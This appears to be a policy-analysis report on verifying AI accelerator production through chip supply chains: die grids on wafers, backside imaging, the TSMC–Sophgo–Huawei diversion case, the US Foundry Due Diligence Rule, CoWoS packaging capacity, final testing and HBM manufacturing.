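The main advantage of checking the die grid is early warning. Fabs often plan on one to one and a half days per mask layer, so an 81-mask wafer takes roughly three to four months to finish. The grid appears after the first few layers, so an inspector could notice a switch to large dies about three months before the first finished wafer leaves the fab, and longer before any reach a packaging plant.

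### Large dies in other products, and accelerators with small ones

Graphics cards are the hardest chips to tell apart from AI accelerators. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, and its L40S, a data-centre accelerator for AI, use the same die. Inspecting the wafer could not distinguish them, because the differences arise later, in the board, the cooling and the customer. Neither uses HBM, so the usual evidence would be missing at the packaging plant too. An agreement to cover such chips would have to either count the gaming cards as accelerators or track the dies after they leave the fab.

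Server processors such as Intel's Emerald Rapids, which is in the table, and Broadcom's top network switch chips also have very large dies. Their designs differ from those of accelerators, so a closer look could tell them apart. The share of large dies that are not accelerators depends on the line, and nobody publishes it. If accelerators take 12 percent of advanced wafers, as in Epoch AI's 2025 estimate, and other very large dies take 6 percent, which is a guess, then two in three wafers with very large dies would hold accelerators.

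Small dies are the bigger problem, because designers have good reasons to split an accelerator into several dies. A defect that ruins an 800 mm² die wastes a sixty-fourth of a wafer, while the same defect on a small die wastes a five-hundredth. AMD's MI300X, introduced in 2023, has eight compute dies of about 115 mm², stacked on larger dies that handle memory and connections. The compute dies are the size of phone processors, so an inspector relying on die size alone would not have flagged the line making them.

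The US company Cerebras makes an accelerator that takes up nearly the whole wafer. TSMC prints an ordinary-looking grid of fields and then runs wiring across the lanes between them, so the wafer is not cut into dies. The chip uses no HBM. An inspector who had seen one would easily recognise another, but a checklist limited to dies near 800 mm² with HBM alongside would not cover this chip.

High-NA EUV scanners will push more designers toward smaller dies. These machines collect light over a wider angle to print finer lines, and their optics shrink the mask pattern eightfold in one direction instead of fourfold. This halves the height of the exposure field, which becomes 26 × 16.5 mm, or 429 mm². An H100-sized die doesn't fit in that field, so the fab would have to print each High-NA layer in two exposures and join them accurately, or the designer would have to divide the chip. A wafer holds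 132 dies of 429 mm², an ordinary number for desktop or server processors. The effect will be gradual, since only the finest layers need High-NA and fabs can print the rest with full-size fields. Intel received the first machine at the end of 2023 and has planned to use the technology for the process after 18A.

Someone determined to cheat could also split a die into smaller ones to avoid suspicion. This would require a new design, more packaging steps and some extra power to move data between dies, but these drawbacks are tolerable, and AMD accepts them voluntarily. I would therefore trust large dies as a reason to suspect a line much more than small dies as a reason to clear it.

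### What a picture of the die gives away

If die size leaves doubt, the inspector can examine the pattern inside the die outline. How much is visible depends on the light and which side it enters from.

An ordinary microscope is a poor tool for inspecting a finished die from the front, because the last wiring layers often form a regular power grid that hides the logic below (Huang 2023, *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*). The spacing of the contacts on top is more informative. A die that will sit on an interposer needs contacts about 50 micrometres apart, while one headed for an ordinary package usually has them more than 100 micrometres apart. Accelerators with HBM need the finer spacing, but so do some switches and server processors. The fab or packaging plant adds these contacts at the end, so relying on them loses the three months of warning.

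Infrared light can enter a chip from the back because silicon becomes transparent at wavelengths of about 1,000 to 1,100 nm, where ordinary camera sensors still respond faintly. Huang removed the infrared filter from consumer cameras, lit finished chips from behind with 1,070 nm LEDs, and photographed the lowest wiring layers through the silicon. The sharpest pictures had about 1.1 micrometres per pixel, close to the limit for that wavelength. They showed memory arrays, external connections and areas of dense logic, but not individual logic gates. Huang expects the method to measure a memory block's size to within a few rows or columns, even on processes below 10 nm.

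A picture of the die would be enough to recognise many accelerators. An accelerator die typically has the same compute block repeated dozens of times and large HBM interfaces along its edges. A gaming chip also has repeated blocks, but its memory interface is of a different kind. In the MI300X, however, the HBM interfaces are on the dies underneath, so a picture of the compute die would not show them.

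Huang worked with finished chips that had thin or polished backs. A wafer in the middle of production is about 0.8 mm thick, so it would absorb more of the light and need longer exposures. Intel's 18A and TSMC's A16 processes are a harder obstacle because they put metal power lines on the back of the wafer, the side the picture is taken through. An inspector would have to take the picture before the fab adds that metal.

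Finer images reveal more of a chip's confidential design. *Rapid Mapping of Digital Integrated Circuit Logic Gates via Multi-Spectral Backside Imaging* (Adato, Uyar and colleagues, 2016) explores a way to identify gates too small for infrared light to resolve. Each type of gate has its own arrangement of tiny wires, which reflect some wavelengths and polarisations better than others. In simulations of a 45 nm process, about five measurements per spot distinguished six types of gate with nearly 90 percent accuracy. At that rate, a scanner could map a square centimetre in two to three minutes, or an H100-sized die in around 20. The result would be close to a parts list for the whole chip, which a designer would want to keep from a rival government.

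This is probably less of a threat to current accelerators than it sounds. At 5 nm a gate is about 0.2 micrometres tall, so the roughly 0.75 micrometre spot of light in the simulated microscope would cover several gates at once. Adato and colleagues expect the distinctive reflections to persist as wires shrink, but they did not simulate several gates under one spot.

Electron microscopes can resolve single transistors, but they image only the surface, so a laboratory has to etch or polish away the layers above the transistors, which destroys the die. Airport-type X-ray machines leave the chip intact and show the die's size but little of its circuitry. A more powerful X-ray technique can map transistors without damage, but it needs a light source the size of a building.

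| Method | What an inspector learns | What the owner reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera at 0.1 mm per pixel | Die size and number per wafer | Size of an unreleased chip |
| Microscope on the front | Spacing of contacts, top wiring | Type of package |
| Infrared through the back | Compute blocks, memory, interfaces | The chip's floor plan |
| Electron microscope, layer by layer | Transistors and wiring | Potentially the whole circuit, and one die |

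Secrecy matters most before a chip goes on sale. After that, commercial firms buy it, take it apart and sell the pictures, so a fab owner loses little by letting inspectors compare a wafer with a published image of the same chip. Huang hopes that owners of infrared microscopes will build databases of what chips should look like, mainly to catch fakes. Inspectors could use such a database to check whether the die on the wafer is the one the customer declared, which is easier than working out an unknown chip's purpose.

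### How TSMC made dies for Huawei

TSMC missed that comparison in its best-known diversion case. US rules have barred the company from making advanced chips for Huawei since 2020, but Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, ordered dies from TSMC that ended up in Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator.

In October 2024 TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B and concluded that TSMC had made the die inside. TSMC told the US government and stopped shipping to Sophgo, whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, added Sophgo to the Entity List.

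John Moolenaar, chair of the US House committee on China, has written that Huawei obtained "millions of controlled Ascend logic dies" this way, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. Two million dies of 665 mm², at 80 to a wafer, would take 25,000 wafers even if every die worked. Engineers could have seen the accelerator-sized rectangles on any of those wafers.

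The large dies suggested an accelerator, but that was not suspicious in itself, because Sophgo sold its own AI chips and might plausibly have wanted one. Only a picture of the die from the other end of the supply chain connected the order to Huawei. TSMC had manufactured the original Ascend 910 before the US restrictions, so it may have had an older Huawei layout to compare with the new one, although Huawei could have changed the design enough to prevent a quick match.

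TechInsights found the die only after TSMC had processed the wafers and Huawei had packaged and sold the accelerator. A teardown can therefore prove to an inspector where a die came from, but months too late to stop its production. It also covers only chips that someone can buy.

### The Foundry Due Diligence Rule

The US government responded with a test based on the chip's physical features. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, took effect in January 2025. It covers logic chips made at the 16/14 nm node or below, and any chip with non-planar transistors such as FinFETs. BIS presumes that such a chip is a controlled AI chip for data centres, and a foundry or packaging company that wants to export it has to show otherwise.

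There are three ways to do so:

- BIS has approved the chip's designer, or the designer qualifies as "authorised" because it is based in Taiwan or an allied country, has no parent company in China and lets the foundry report on its orders.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other restricted countries, and attests that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.
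- A packaging company on BIS's approved list gives the same attestation. The original list had 24 companies, including TSMC, Amkor and ASE.

BIS had earlier told foundries to be suspicious of products with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. It found that chips below that threshold could still exceed its performance limits, and that a customer could order dies just under the threshold and have another company combine them in one package.

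*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* says that the leading chipmakers have significant visibility into the designs they make. BIS is less confident. It points out that contracts may forbid a foundry from analysing a customer's design file, and that performance is hard to judge from the file. It therefore chose measures that are easier to verify, namely the process node, which the foundry knows, and the transistor count, which the foundry can get from the packager.

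Nobody counts transistors one by one. The rule multiplies the die's area by the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre, so in practice it is a test of die size adjusted for the node. Dividing 30 billion by approximate published densities gives the area at which a single die reaches the limit:

| Process | Million transistors per mm² | Area at 30 billion (mm²) |
|---|---|---|
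| TSMC 16 nm | 29 | 1,034 |
| TSMC 7 nm | 91 | 330 |
| TSMC 5 nm | 138 | 217 |
| TSMC 3 nm | about 200 | 150 |

A 16 nm die cannot reach the threshold, since one exposure covers at most 858 mm². A 100 mm² phone processor at 3 nm counts as about 20 billion transistors and stays below it. Laptop and desktop chips often exceed it. Apple counts 92 billion transistors in its M3 Max laptop processor, more than the H100's 80 billion. The formula also overstates the transistor counts of real chips, because no designer packs the whole die as tightly as the process allows. It would give the H100 about 112 billion.

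The rule works better than die size for accelerators split across several dies, because it adds up the transistors on all the dies in the package. At 5 nm, one 115 mm² compute die counts as about 16 billion transistors, which would not raise concern on its own, but eight of them count as 127 billion. The foundry can calculate that total only if it packages the chip or trusts the company that does, which is why BIS needed the approved packagers.

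An international agreement could use this arithmetic, but not the list of approved designers. BIS approved Nvidia, AMD and Google's parent company because it trusts them to classify their chips honestly, but they are also among the biggest makers of accelerators, so a cap on AI chips would have to count their wafers. Inspectors would also need to watch the packaging themselves, because neither Washington nor Beijing would accept an attestation from the other country's packagers.

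The rule's status was unclear for much of 2025 and 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that the Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, applies that announcement to a different regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's conduct fits the law firm's reading. In April 2026, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status* (2026) moved the deadline for designers to apply for approval from 13 April to 31 December 2026, which would have been pointless if BIS had dropped the rule.

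In June 2026 two senators, one from each party, urged the administration to go further and stop TSMC and other contract manufacturers from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries, according to Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026). In August Representative Moolenaar asked the government to enforce the 2025 rule. He argued in his letter that the May 2025 announcement had left it unclear whether foundries could export unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the required checks.

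BIS tightened the rule on 19 November 2026. The details are in a Korean trade press article, 이 (2026), *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*. Designers can no longer rely on a foundry's or packager's attestation if they or their ultimate parent are in China, Russia or other listed countries, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. They can use only the approved or authorised designer route. The change aims to stop Chinese firms from using shell companies in Southeast Asia to order AI chips in pieces that each fall below the threshold. It is already in force, and comments are open until 19 January 2027.

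The change affects far more than accelerators. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* had warned that an exporter without a reliable attestation could lose permission to ship even a 16 nm chip far below the performance limit. Three days after the tightening took effect, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) reported that TSMC had paused deliveries to Chinese customers and that the new controls threatened chips for phones, televisions and cars. A 16 nm television chip cannot reach 30 billion transistors on a single die, but its Chinese designer can no longer use the packager's attestation to prove this and would need an export licence.

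## Advanced packaging and final test

An inspector who finds 800 mm² dies on a logic wafer doesn't know whether they will go into AI accelerators or server processors. The inspector can resolve much of this uncertainty at the packaging plant, where high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is added. Few other products need this kind of packaging, though server processors are starting to use it in large numbers.

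### From interposer to finished package

CoWoS stands for chip on wafer on substrate, which is roughly the order of assembly. A plant places chips on an interposer wafer, cuts the wafer up and mounts the pieces on substrates, the small circuit boards that form the base of each package. *AI Expansion* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) describes the steps for CoWoS-S, the version with a solid silicon interposer.

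The interposer starts as a blank wafer. A lithography tool marks where thousands of holes will go, and a deep-etch machine etches them partway into the silicon. Deposition tools line each hole with an insulator and a metal barrier, and a plating bath fills it with copper to form a through-silicon via (TSV), which will later carry power or signals through the interposer. The plant then builds a few layers of copper wiring on top and adds tiny copper pillars capped with solder.

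Making a silicon interposer doesn't need fine lithography, because the interposer has no transistors. A visitor could mistake the line for an old logic fab. Contractors such as ASE and Amkor have to buy silicon interposers from a foundry such as Taiwan's UMC, so inspectors could log deliveries of interposer wafers to these contractors.

The grid of interposers on the wafer is a better clue than the tools. TSMC's product page *CoWoS* lists the largest silicon interposer at about 2,700 mm², or 3.3 times the area a scanner can print in one exposure. A square interposer of that size is 52 mm on a side, and about 17 fit on a wafer, in rows of two, four, five, four and two. The low-resolution camera that counts dies at the logic fab could count these too.

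Next, bonding machines place tested logic dies face down on the interposer wafer and set the HBM stacks beside them, and an oven melts the solder to join everything. For Nvidia's Rubin, each site on the wafer gets two compute dies and eight HBM stacks. An inspector learns more here than at any other step, because the HBM can be seen both when someone loads the stacks into the machine and afterwards, when rows of identical small rectangles sit beside the large ones on the wafer. A camera can see these rows without resolving any circuitry.

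Dispensers then run liquid resin under the dies to protect the solder joints, and a second oven hardens it. A press moulds thicker resin around the dies and a polisher levels the top. The plant turns the wafer over and grinds the interposer from nearly 800 micrometres down to about 100 to expose the copper ends of the TSVs. It adds larger solder bumps to that side, saws the wafer into pieces and bonds each piece to a substrate.

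Substrate makers build to order for one package design, so a new accelerator needs a new substrate, much as it needs a new mask set. AMD (2026) names Unimicron, Nan Ya PCB and Kinsus as its Taiwanese substrate partners. Their delivery records would show how many packages a plant expects to build, but they would cover all large processors, not only accelerators.

Most of the machines, such as bonders, ovens, moulding presses and saws, are also found in plants that package phone chips. The distinctive sign is their use on interposer wafers. Once an inspector has confirmed this, they can estimate the plant's maximum output from its bonders, as they can from the scanners at the logic fab. A plant that processes 10,000 interposer wafers a month, with 17 packages per wafer and ten pieces per package, makes 1.7 million placements. If each bonder makes 500 placements an hour and runs three quarters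 of the time (both assumed), it makes 270,000 a month, so the plant needs seven. The inspector could get the actual speed from the machines' logs.

### Three versions of CoWoS

CoWoS-R replaces the silicon interposer with layers of copper and polymer, whose finest lines are 2 micrometres wide. CoWoS-L puts small silicon bridges under the places where dies meet and sets them in a moulded interposer with coarser wiring. TSMC began volume production of CoWoS-R in 2023 and CoWoS-L in 2024, and recommends them for interposers larger than the 2,700 mm² limit.

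The equipment depends on the type of interposer. In the CoWoS-L sequence that AnySilicon describes, the plant places small dies among upright copper posts, fills the gaps with moulding compound, polishes the surface flat and adds wiring. It therefore moulds twice, once to make the interposer and again after placing the logic and HBM. A CoWoS-R interposer contains no silicon, so it needs no deep-etched holes. An inspector who treated deep-etch machines as a required sign of accelerator packaging would wrongly clear a CoWoS-R line.

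For Nvidia's products, the CoWoS version is a fair guide to the type of chip inside. Nvidia uses CoWoS-L for all its AI processors and CoWoS-R for Vera, its server processor, according to a Morgan Stanley note quoted in *AMD's EPYC Venice To Outpace NVIDIA's Vera CPUs* (Mujtaba, 2026). 华尔街见闻's *谁在抢CoWoS？* reports that Nvidia's Spectrum and Quantum network switches use CoWoS-S. Other customers could match versions to chips differently, since TSMC also offers CoWoS-R for connecting HBM.

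### Capacity in 2026

Outside estimates of TSMC's packaging capacity at the end of 2026 have risen by about half in a year. In late 2025 DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade newspaper, expected growth to slow, partly because US export restrictions would cut accelerator sales to China. By July 2026 TSMC's builders were working round the clock, and equipment makers expected TSMC to exceed its original year-end plan of 110,000 wafers a month, according to 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026). The bank Mizuho raised its estimate that month because of demand for server processors, according to TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026).

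Three more estimates in the table come from TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* and *TSMC Reportedly Expands Outsourcing of Key CoWoS Front-End Step to OSATs*, and AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (all 2026).

| Source | When | TSMC's CoWoS wafers a month in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DIGITIMES | Late 2025 | 88,000 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | 90,000–110,000 |
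| TrendForce | June 2026 | 120,000–140,000 |
| TechNews, citing Mizuho | July 2026 | 140,000 |
| 东方财富网 | July 2026 | Over 130,000 |
| TrendForce | August 2026 | 130,000–140,000 |
| AsiaAI.FYI | September 2026 | 130,000 |

The recent figures agree well, probably in part because they rely on the same few equipment suppliers and bank analysts. They also leave out contractors, which account for another 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month of new capacity, according to the June report.

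*TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) gives 200,000 wafers a month as the minimum, while optimists in the supply chain expect 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of the year. With steady growth from 135,000 a month, TSMC would process about 2.0 million wafers over 2027 if it ended the year at 200,000 a month, and about 2.4 million if it ended at 260,000.

Another forecast provides a check on those totals. DIGITIMES's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026) projects shipments of 26 million high-end cloud accelerators in 2027, 85.8 percent of them using TSMC packaging. That is 22.3 million packages, or nine to eleven per wafer, which is plausible because the newest interposers are larger than 2,700 mm² and some wafers carry other products.

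### Which other products use it

An HBM3 stack has 1,024 data lines, and HBM4 doubles that. An ordinary substrate can't fit so many wires into the millimetre or so between the stack and the processor, so nearly every chip with HBM needs an interposer or a bridge. A phone processor doesn't need either because it has far fewer connections to its memory.

By 2025, four accelerator designers used almost nine tenths of CoWoS capacity, so a sign that a plant does CoWoS packaging is far stronger evidence of accelerator production than an EUV scanner. CoWoS has also been used for other chips, but their markets were small. TSMC lists a Xilinx programmable chip as its first CoWoS product, in 2012. A HiSilicon processor followed in 2014, and a Fujitsu supercomputer processor and MediaTek networking chips came later.

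AMD's new server processor, EPYC Venice, could weaken that evidence. Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027* reports analysts' estimates that Venice will use 50,000 of about 1.4 million CoWoS wafers in 2026 and about 270,000 of 2.7 million in 2027, raising its share from under 4 percent to 10 percent. Morgan Stanley forecasts 1.25 million Venice processors in 2026 and 6.75 million in 2027, as reported by Mujtaba. Both years work out to 25 processors per wafer, so the wafer and processor estimates very likely come from one model and don't confirm each other. Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, also attributes the forecast of this shift to Morgan Stanley.

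The demand looks real, but much of it may never reach a TSMC packaging line. AMD says it is developing Venice's package, a bridge design, with the contractors ASE and SPIL. DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026) reported on 23 November that TSMC serves accelerator customers first and that server processor orders are moving to ASE, SPIL and Amkor. TSMC will probably produce 2.0 to 2.4 million wafers in 2027, so a forecast of 2.7 million has to include contractors' lines or orders that will go unfilled. The estimates don't split Venice's 270,000 wafers between TSMC and the contractors.

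Nvidia's Vera should take at least another 100,000 wafers in 2027, according to 华尔街见闻. Together with Venice, that would bring server processors to about 14 percent of the forecast total, not counting switches. If processors go mainly to contractors, TSMC's own CoWoS plants will make accelerators almost exclusively, and the indicator will be stronger there. The contractors' 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month come to 600,000 to 720,000 a year, and Venice alone could fill 38 to 45 percent of that, so an inspector at a contractor's plant should start from roughly even odds that a line is making accelerators.

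HBM separates most of these products, as the table shows.

| Product | Type | Packaging | HBM in the package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | AI accelerator | CoWoS-L | Yes |
| Nvidia Vera | Server processor | CoWoS-R | No |
| AMD EPYC Venice | Server processor | Silicon bridges | No |
| Nvidia Spectrum, Quantum | Network switches | CoWoS-S | No |
| Broadcom Jericho | Router chip | Interposer | Yes |
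| Fujitsu A64FX | Supercomputer processor | CoWoS | Yes |

Suppose the inspector at the contractor starts with a 50 percent estimate that the line makes accelerators, and that 95 percent of accelerator lines and 5 percent of other lines place HBM. Seeing a bonder place HBM stacks raises the estimate to 95 percent. Watching for long enough and seeing none lowers it to 5 percent. The shares of lines that place HBM are guesses, but the share for other lines would be much higher than 5 percent only at a plant with many orders for router or supercomputer chips, which can also use HBM.

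### Following wafers to the packaging plant

Finished logic wafers leave a fab in sealed boxes that usually hold 25. An inspector at the loading dock could record the number of boxes, their seals and their destination without learning anything about the design. A box of Rubin wafers holds enough dies for 800 accelerators before losses. A fab that sends 10,000 wafers a month to a CoWoS plant ships 400 boxes.

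Inspectors need to trace wafers to a particular packaging line, because the same company, and sometimes the same building, may also package phone processors. The list of possible destinations is growing. TSMC used to keep the chip-on-wafer stage mostly in-house and outsource the later mounting on substrates. In August 2026 TrendForce relayed a Korean report that TSMC would now send much more of the chip-on-wafer work to contractors including ASE. Some chip designers want TSMC to ship finished wafers straight to ASE or SPIL, which would do all the packaging. TSMC's packaging records would then not cover those wafers, and inspectors would have only the log at the fab's dock to link them to their destination.

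Wafers from TSMC's Arizona fab may still have to be shipped to Taiwan for packaging, according to AsiaAI.FYI. These shipments create customs records in two countries, which an inspector can compare with the fab's log.

Packaging also gives early notice of expansion. Equipment takes seven to nine months to arrive after an order, according to Chen, so tools ordered in December 2026 will reach the floor in the summer or autumn of 2027. The building has to be ready by then, and a new cleanroom is visible by satellite well before anyone installs a bonder. Chen and Chen reported Nvidia's bookings in December 2025, up to two years before the work, in *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27*. Nvidia reserved about 800,000 to 850,000 wafers for 2026 alone.

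Outsiders learn about bookings for advanced packaging capacity only through leaks from suppliers, and a customer can cancel or resell a slot. An agreement could require packagers to declare their bookings. A new packaging building shows only that its owner expects demand, and in 2027 some of that demand will be for server processors rather than AI accelerators.

### Testing the dies and the finished package

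A probe card is used to test each die before packaging. It holds thousands of needles or more, arranged to match one contact layout, so a new die design nearly always needs new cards. An inspector could keep a register of these cards as easily as a register of masks. The spacing of the needles shows whether the die will be mounted on an interposer, and their outline shows the die's size. However, the old cards still fit if a designer changes the circuits but leaves the contacts in the same places.

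Makers of accelerators have a strong reason to test bare dies thoroughly. If a plant bonds a faulty die to an interposer, it may have to scrap the good HBM stacks beside it. Epoch AI includes such losses in its estimates of what each accelerator costs to make. Makers of server processors with many dies in one package have much the same reason to test thoroughly.

After packaging, chips can go through final test, burn-in and system-level test, though not every product gets every stage. Burn-in runs a chip hot and at raised voltage, often for hours, so that weak parts fail before they reach customers. It sometimes happens on the wafer, before packaging. In system-level test, the package sits in a socket on a board like the one in a server and runs real software.

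Accelerators are demanding to package and test because they draw so much power. An H100 draws up to 700 watts and its successors draw 1,000 or more, compared with a few watts for a phone processor. A test floor for accelerators therefore needs large power supplies and sockets with powerful cooling, often liquid. It also needs many sockets. If each package spends 30 minutes in system-level test, 100,000 packages a month need 50,000 socket-hours. A socket in use three quarters of the time provides 540 hours a month, so the plant needs 93 sockets. Phone processors that take one minute each would need four sockets for the same volume. These test times are assumptions, and an inspector would need the real ones, which vary by product and usually shorten as production matures.

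Power draw is a poor way to distinguish accelerators from other large chips. Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card draws 575 watts and the biggest server processors about 500, so both also need strong cooling. The testers help little, because the two main suppliers, Advantest of Japan and Teradyne of the United States, sell the same families of machine for phone processors, switches and accelerators. An operator can also reduce power draw by testing one part of a chip at a time, though this takes longer. Many kilowatt sockets on a test floor are good evidence of accelerators today, but they will become weaker evidence as server processors draw more power. Test programs that exercise HBM would be a better indicator, but an inspector would need access to the software.

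Specialist contractors do much of the final testing. King Yuan Electronics in Taiwan, for example, tests chips for Nvidia. An inspection plan that covers only fabs and packaging plants would miss a stage where every good package passes through a test socket and inspectors could simply count the finished units.

### More plants, and packages without interposers

Inspectors could once have covered most accelerator packaging by visiting a few TSMC sites. Now that ASE, SPIL and Amkor also do this work, inspectors would need access to plants in several countries, including plants that mainly package chips for phones, cars and radios. TrendForce (2026) ties the spread to a CoWoS shortage that has lasted since 2023 and expects the shortage to ease slightly by 2027. That might slow the spread, but the contractors will have installed their lines by then.

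China's packagers are harder to assess because the estimates for TSMC omit them and no Chinese company is on the US list of approved packagers. DIGITIMES named SJ Semiconductor among the companies expanding CoWoS-like capacity, and 华尔街见闻 describes JCET as trying to catch up. *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Wilcox, 2026) traces how Tongfu Microelectronics gained American know-how. In 2016 Tongfu's affiliates bought 85 percent of AMD's packaging plants in Suzhou and in Penang, Malaysia, mostly with money from a Chinese state fund. They also received a permanent licence to use AMD's technology at those plants for any customer. A Tongfu filing from that year names Huawei's chip design arm as an important customer.

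Wilcox found no public record that Tongfu has used the licensed technology for anyone except AMD, and Tongfu has declined to say whether the Penang plant packages Huawei's accelerators. The licence covers the groundwork for advanced packaging, but a working interposer line requires considerably more. The two plants also do a great deal of legitimate work. AMD bought $1.5 billion of services from them in the first nine months of 2025, so a busy factory floor is weak evidence of illicit work.

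A Chinese securities report that Wilcox cites concluded in March 2026 that packaging, not wafer fabrication, limited China's deployment of AI chips. If so, counting packages would be a better way to estimate Chinese accelerator output than counting wafers at SMIC.

Changes of format will also make the counts harder to interpret. TSMC plans to replace the round interposer wafer with a rectangular panel, in a process called CoPoS. TrendForce expects pilot production in mid-2027 and full production in 2028 or 2029, at Chiayi in Taiwan and in Arizona. AMD has already qualified a panel version of its bridge package with the Taiwanese contractor PTI. A 310 mm square panel would hold 25 interposers of 52 mm, compared with 17 on a wafer, because square pieces waste less space on a square sheet. A plant that switched could therefore report fewer sheets a month and still ship more accelerators. Inspectors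 would have to count packages, or at least record the size of every sheet.

Intel's EMIB process embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate, and a bonder places the logic and HBM directly on top, so there is no interposer wafer to count. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, faced questions about competition from EMIB at the company's July earnings conference (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Intel has packaging plants in the United States, and a customer short of CoWoS slots has good reason to try them. An inspector looking for deep-etch machines and interposer wafers would find neither on an EMIB line, but would still see someone loading HBM stacks into a bonder.

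## High-bandwidth memory: production and deliveries

Packaging plants get their HBM stacks from a handful of memory factories. Inspectors could look for the extra machines that a memory line needs when it switches to HBM, or count the finished stacks delivered to a packaging plant. The count is the stronger indicator because few products other than accelerators use HBM. However, it misses accelerators that don't use HBM, which Huawei now makes in large numbers.

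### How HBM differs from ordinary memory

HBM is a kind of DRAM that stores data in the same kind of cells as PC memory but connects to the processor differently. A PC's memory dies sit in separate packages on a module, which exchanges data with the processor over 64 lines. In HBM, TSVs run through a stack of 8 to 16 thinned dies to a base die that communicates with the processor. A stack of the newest generation, HBM4, has 2,048 data lines and moves about 2,000 GB a second, roughly 45 times as much as a common module of DDR5, the current standard PC memory. The stack measures about 12.8 × 11 mm, according to ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

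That speed takes a lot of silicon. Micron told investors in 2024 that HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, took about three times as many wafers as DDR5 for the same number of bits on the same process. The TSVs and the wide interface make each die larger, and one bad die or joint can ruin a whole stack. SemiAnalysis' *The Memory Wall* puts HBM's cost per gigabyte at three or more times that of DDR5.

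Inspectors could look for the effect in shipping records. If a memory maker moves a fifth of its wafers to HBM, those wafers produce a third as many bits as before, so its total bit output falls by about 13 percent while its wafer starts stay the same. Trouble with a new process could cause a similar drop, but most companies would fix that within a few quarters.

### From memory wafer to tested stack

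A memory maker first builds the cells with the same tools it uses for PC memory. It then adds thousands of TSVs as a packaging plant does for an interposer, but with finer holes. *Tackling Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era* (An and Zhao of the US toolmaker Applied Materials, 2026) describes TSVs under 3 micrometres wide and more than ten times as deep. SK hynix lists more than 20,000 TSVs for HBM4. After polishing off the extra copper, the maker adds the top wiring and plates tiny bumps onto it.

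Next, a machine glues the wafer face down to a carrier, a stiff plate that supports it during thinning. Grinders thin the wafer from almost 800 micrometres to between 30 and 50, about half the thickness of a sheet of paper, and expose the buried ends of the TSVs. Deposition tools add films that stop the thin silicon from curling. The maker then puts contacts on the back, releases the wafer from the carrier and saws it into dies.

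SK hynix stacks the memory dies, heats the whole stack to form all the solder joints at once, and then fills the gaps with liquid resin. Samsung and Micron put an insulating film between the dies and use a thermocompression bonder, which presses and heats each die in turn. An SK hynix plant therefore needs more ovens and moulding presses, while a Samsung or Micron plant needs more thermocompression bonders.

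Memory makers also plan to use hybrid bonding, which joins copper directly to copper without bumps. They had expected to need it for 16-die stacks, but the standards body JEDEC raised the height limit from 720 to 775 micrometres, which leaves room for bumps, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding*. SK hynix has verified a 12-die hybrid-bonded stack and is still raising the yield, according to Wccftech's *SK hynix verifies 12 die hybrid bonded HBM stack*. Memory makers will probably switch around the end of the decade, according to Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026). Inspectors would then need a new list of HBM tools, and hybrid bonders would be harder to interpret as a sign of HBM production because logic chip makers already use them.

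Memory makers used to produce a standard base die on their own lines. For HBM4, SK hynix buys base dies from TSMC, so inspectors could also log shipments of base-die wafers between the two companies. Nvidia and AMD plan to order custom base dies, which would show whose accelerator a stack is for.

The maker tests each stack before shipping it. Taller stacks have lower yields because each joining step can fail. If each of 12 steps succeeds 99 percent of the time, 89 percent of stacks survive, compared with 69 percent if each step succeeds 97 percent of the time. SK hynix's overall yield is around 70 percent, according to *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026).

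### What an inspector would see on a converting line

A memory line that converts to HBM keeps its scanners and most of its other tools, because the memory cells barely change. The new machines are for the later steps, and each has other uses.

| Step | Machines that arrive | Other products that need them |
|---|---|---|
| TSV etch and fill | Deep-etch tools, copper plating baths | Interposers, camera sensors, stacked server memory |
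| Temporary bonding | Machines that attach wafers to carriers and release them | Logic chips with back-side power |
| Thinning to 30–50 micrometres | Grinders and polishers | Flash memory for phones |
| Stacking | Thermocompression bonders, or ovens and moulding presses | Accelerator packaging, stacked server memory |

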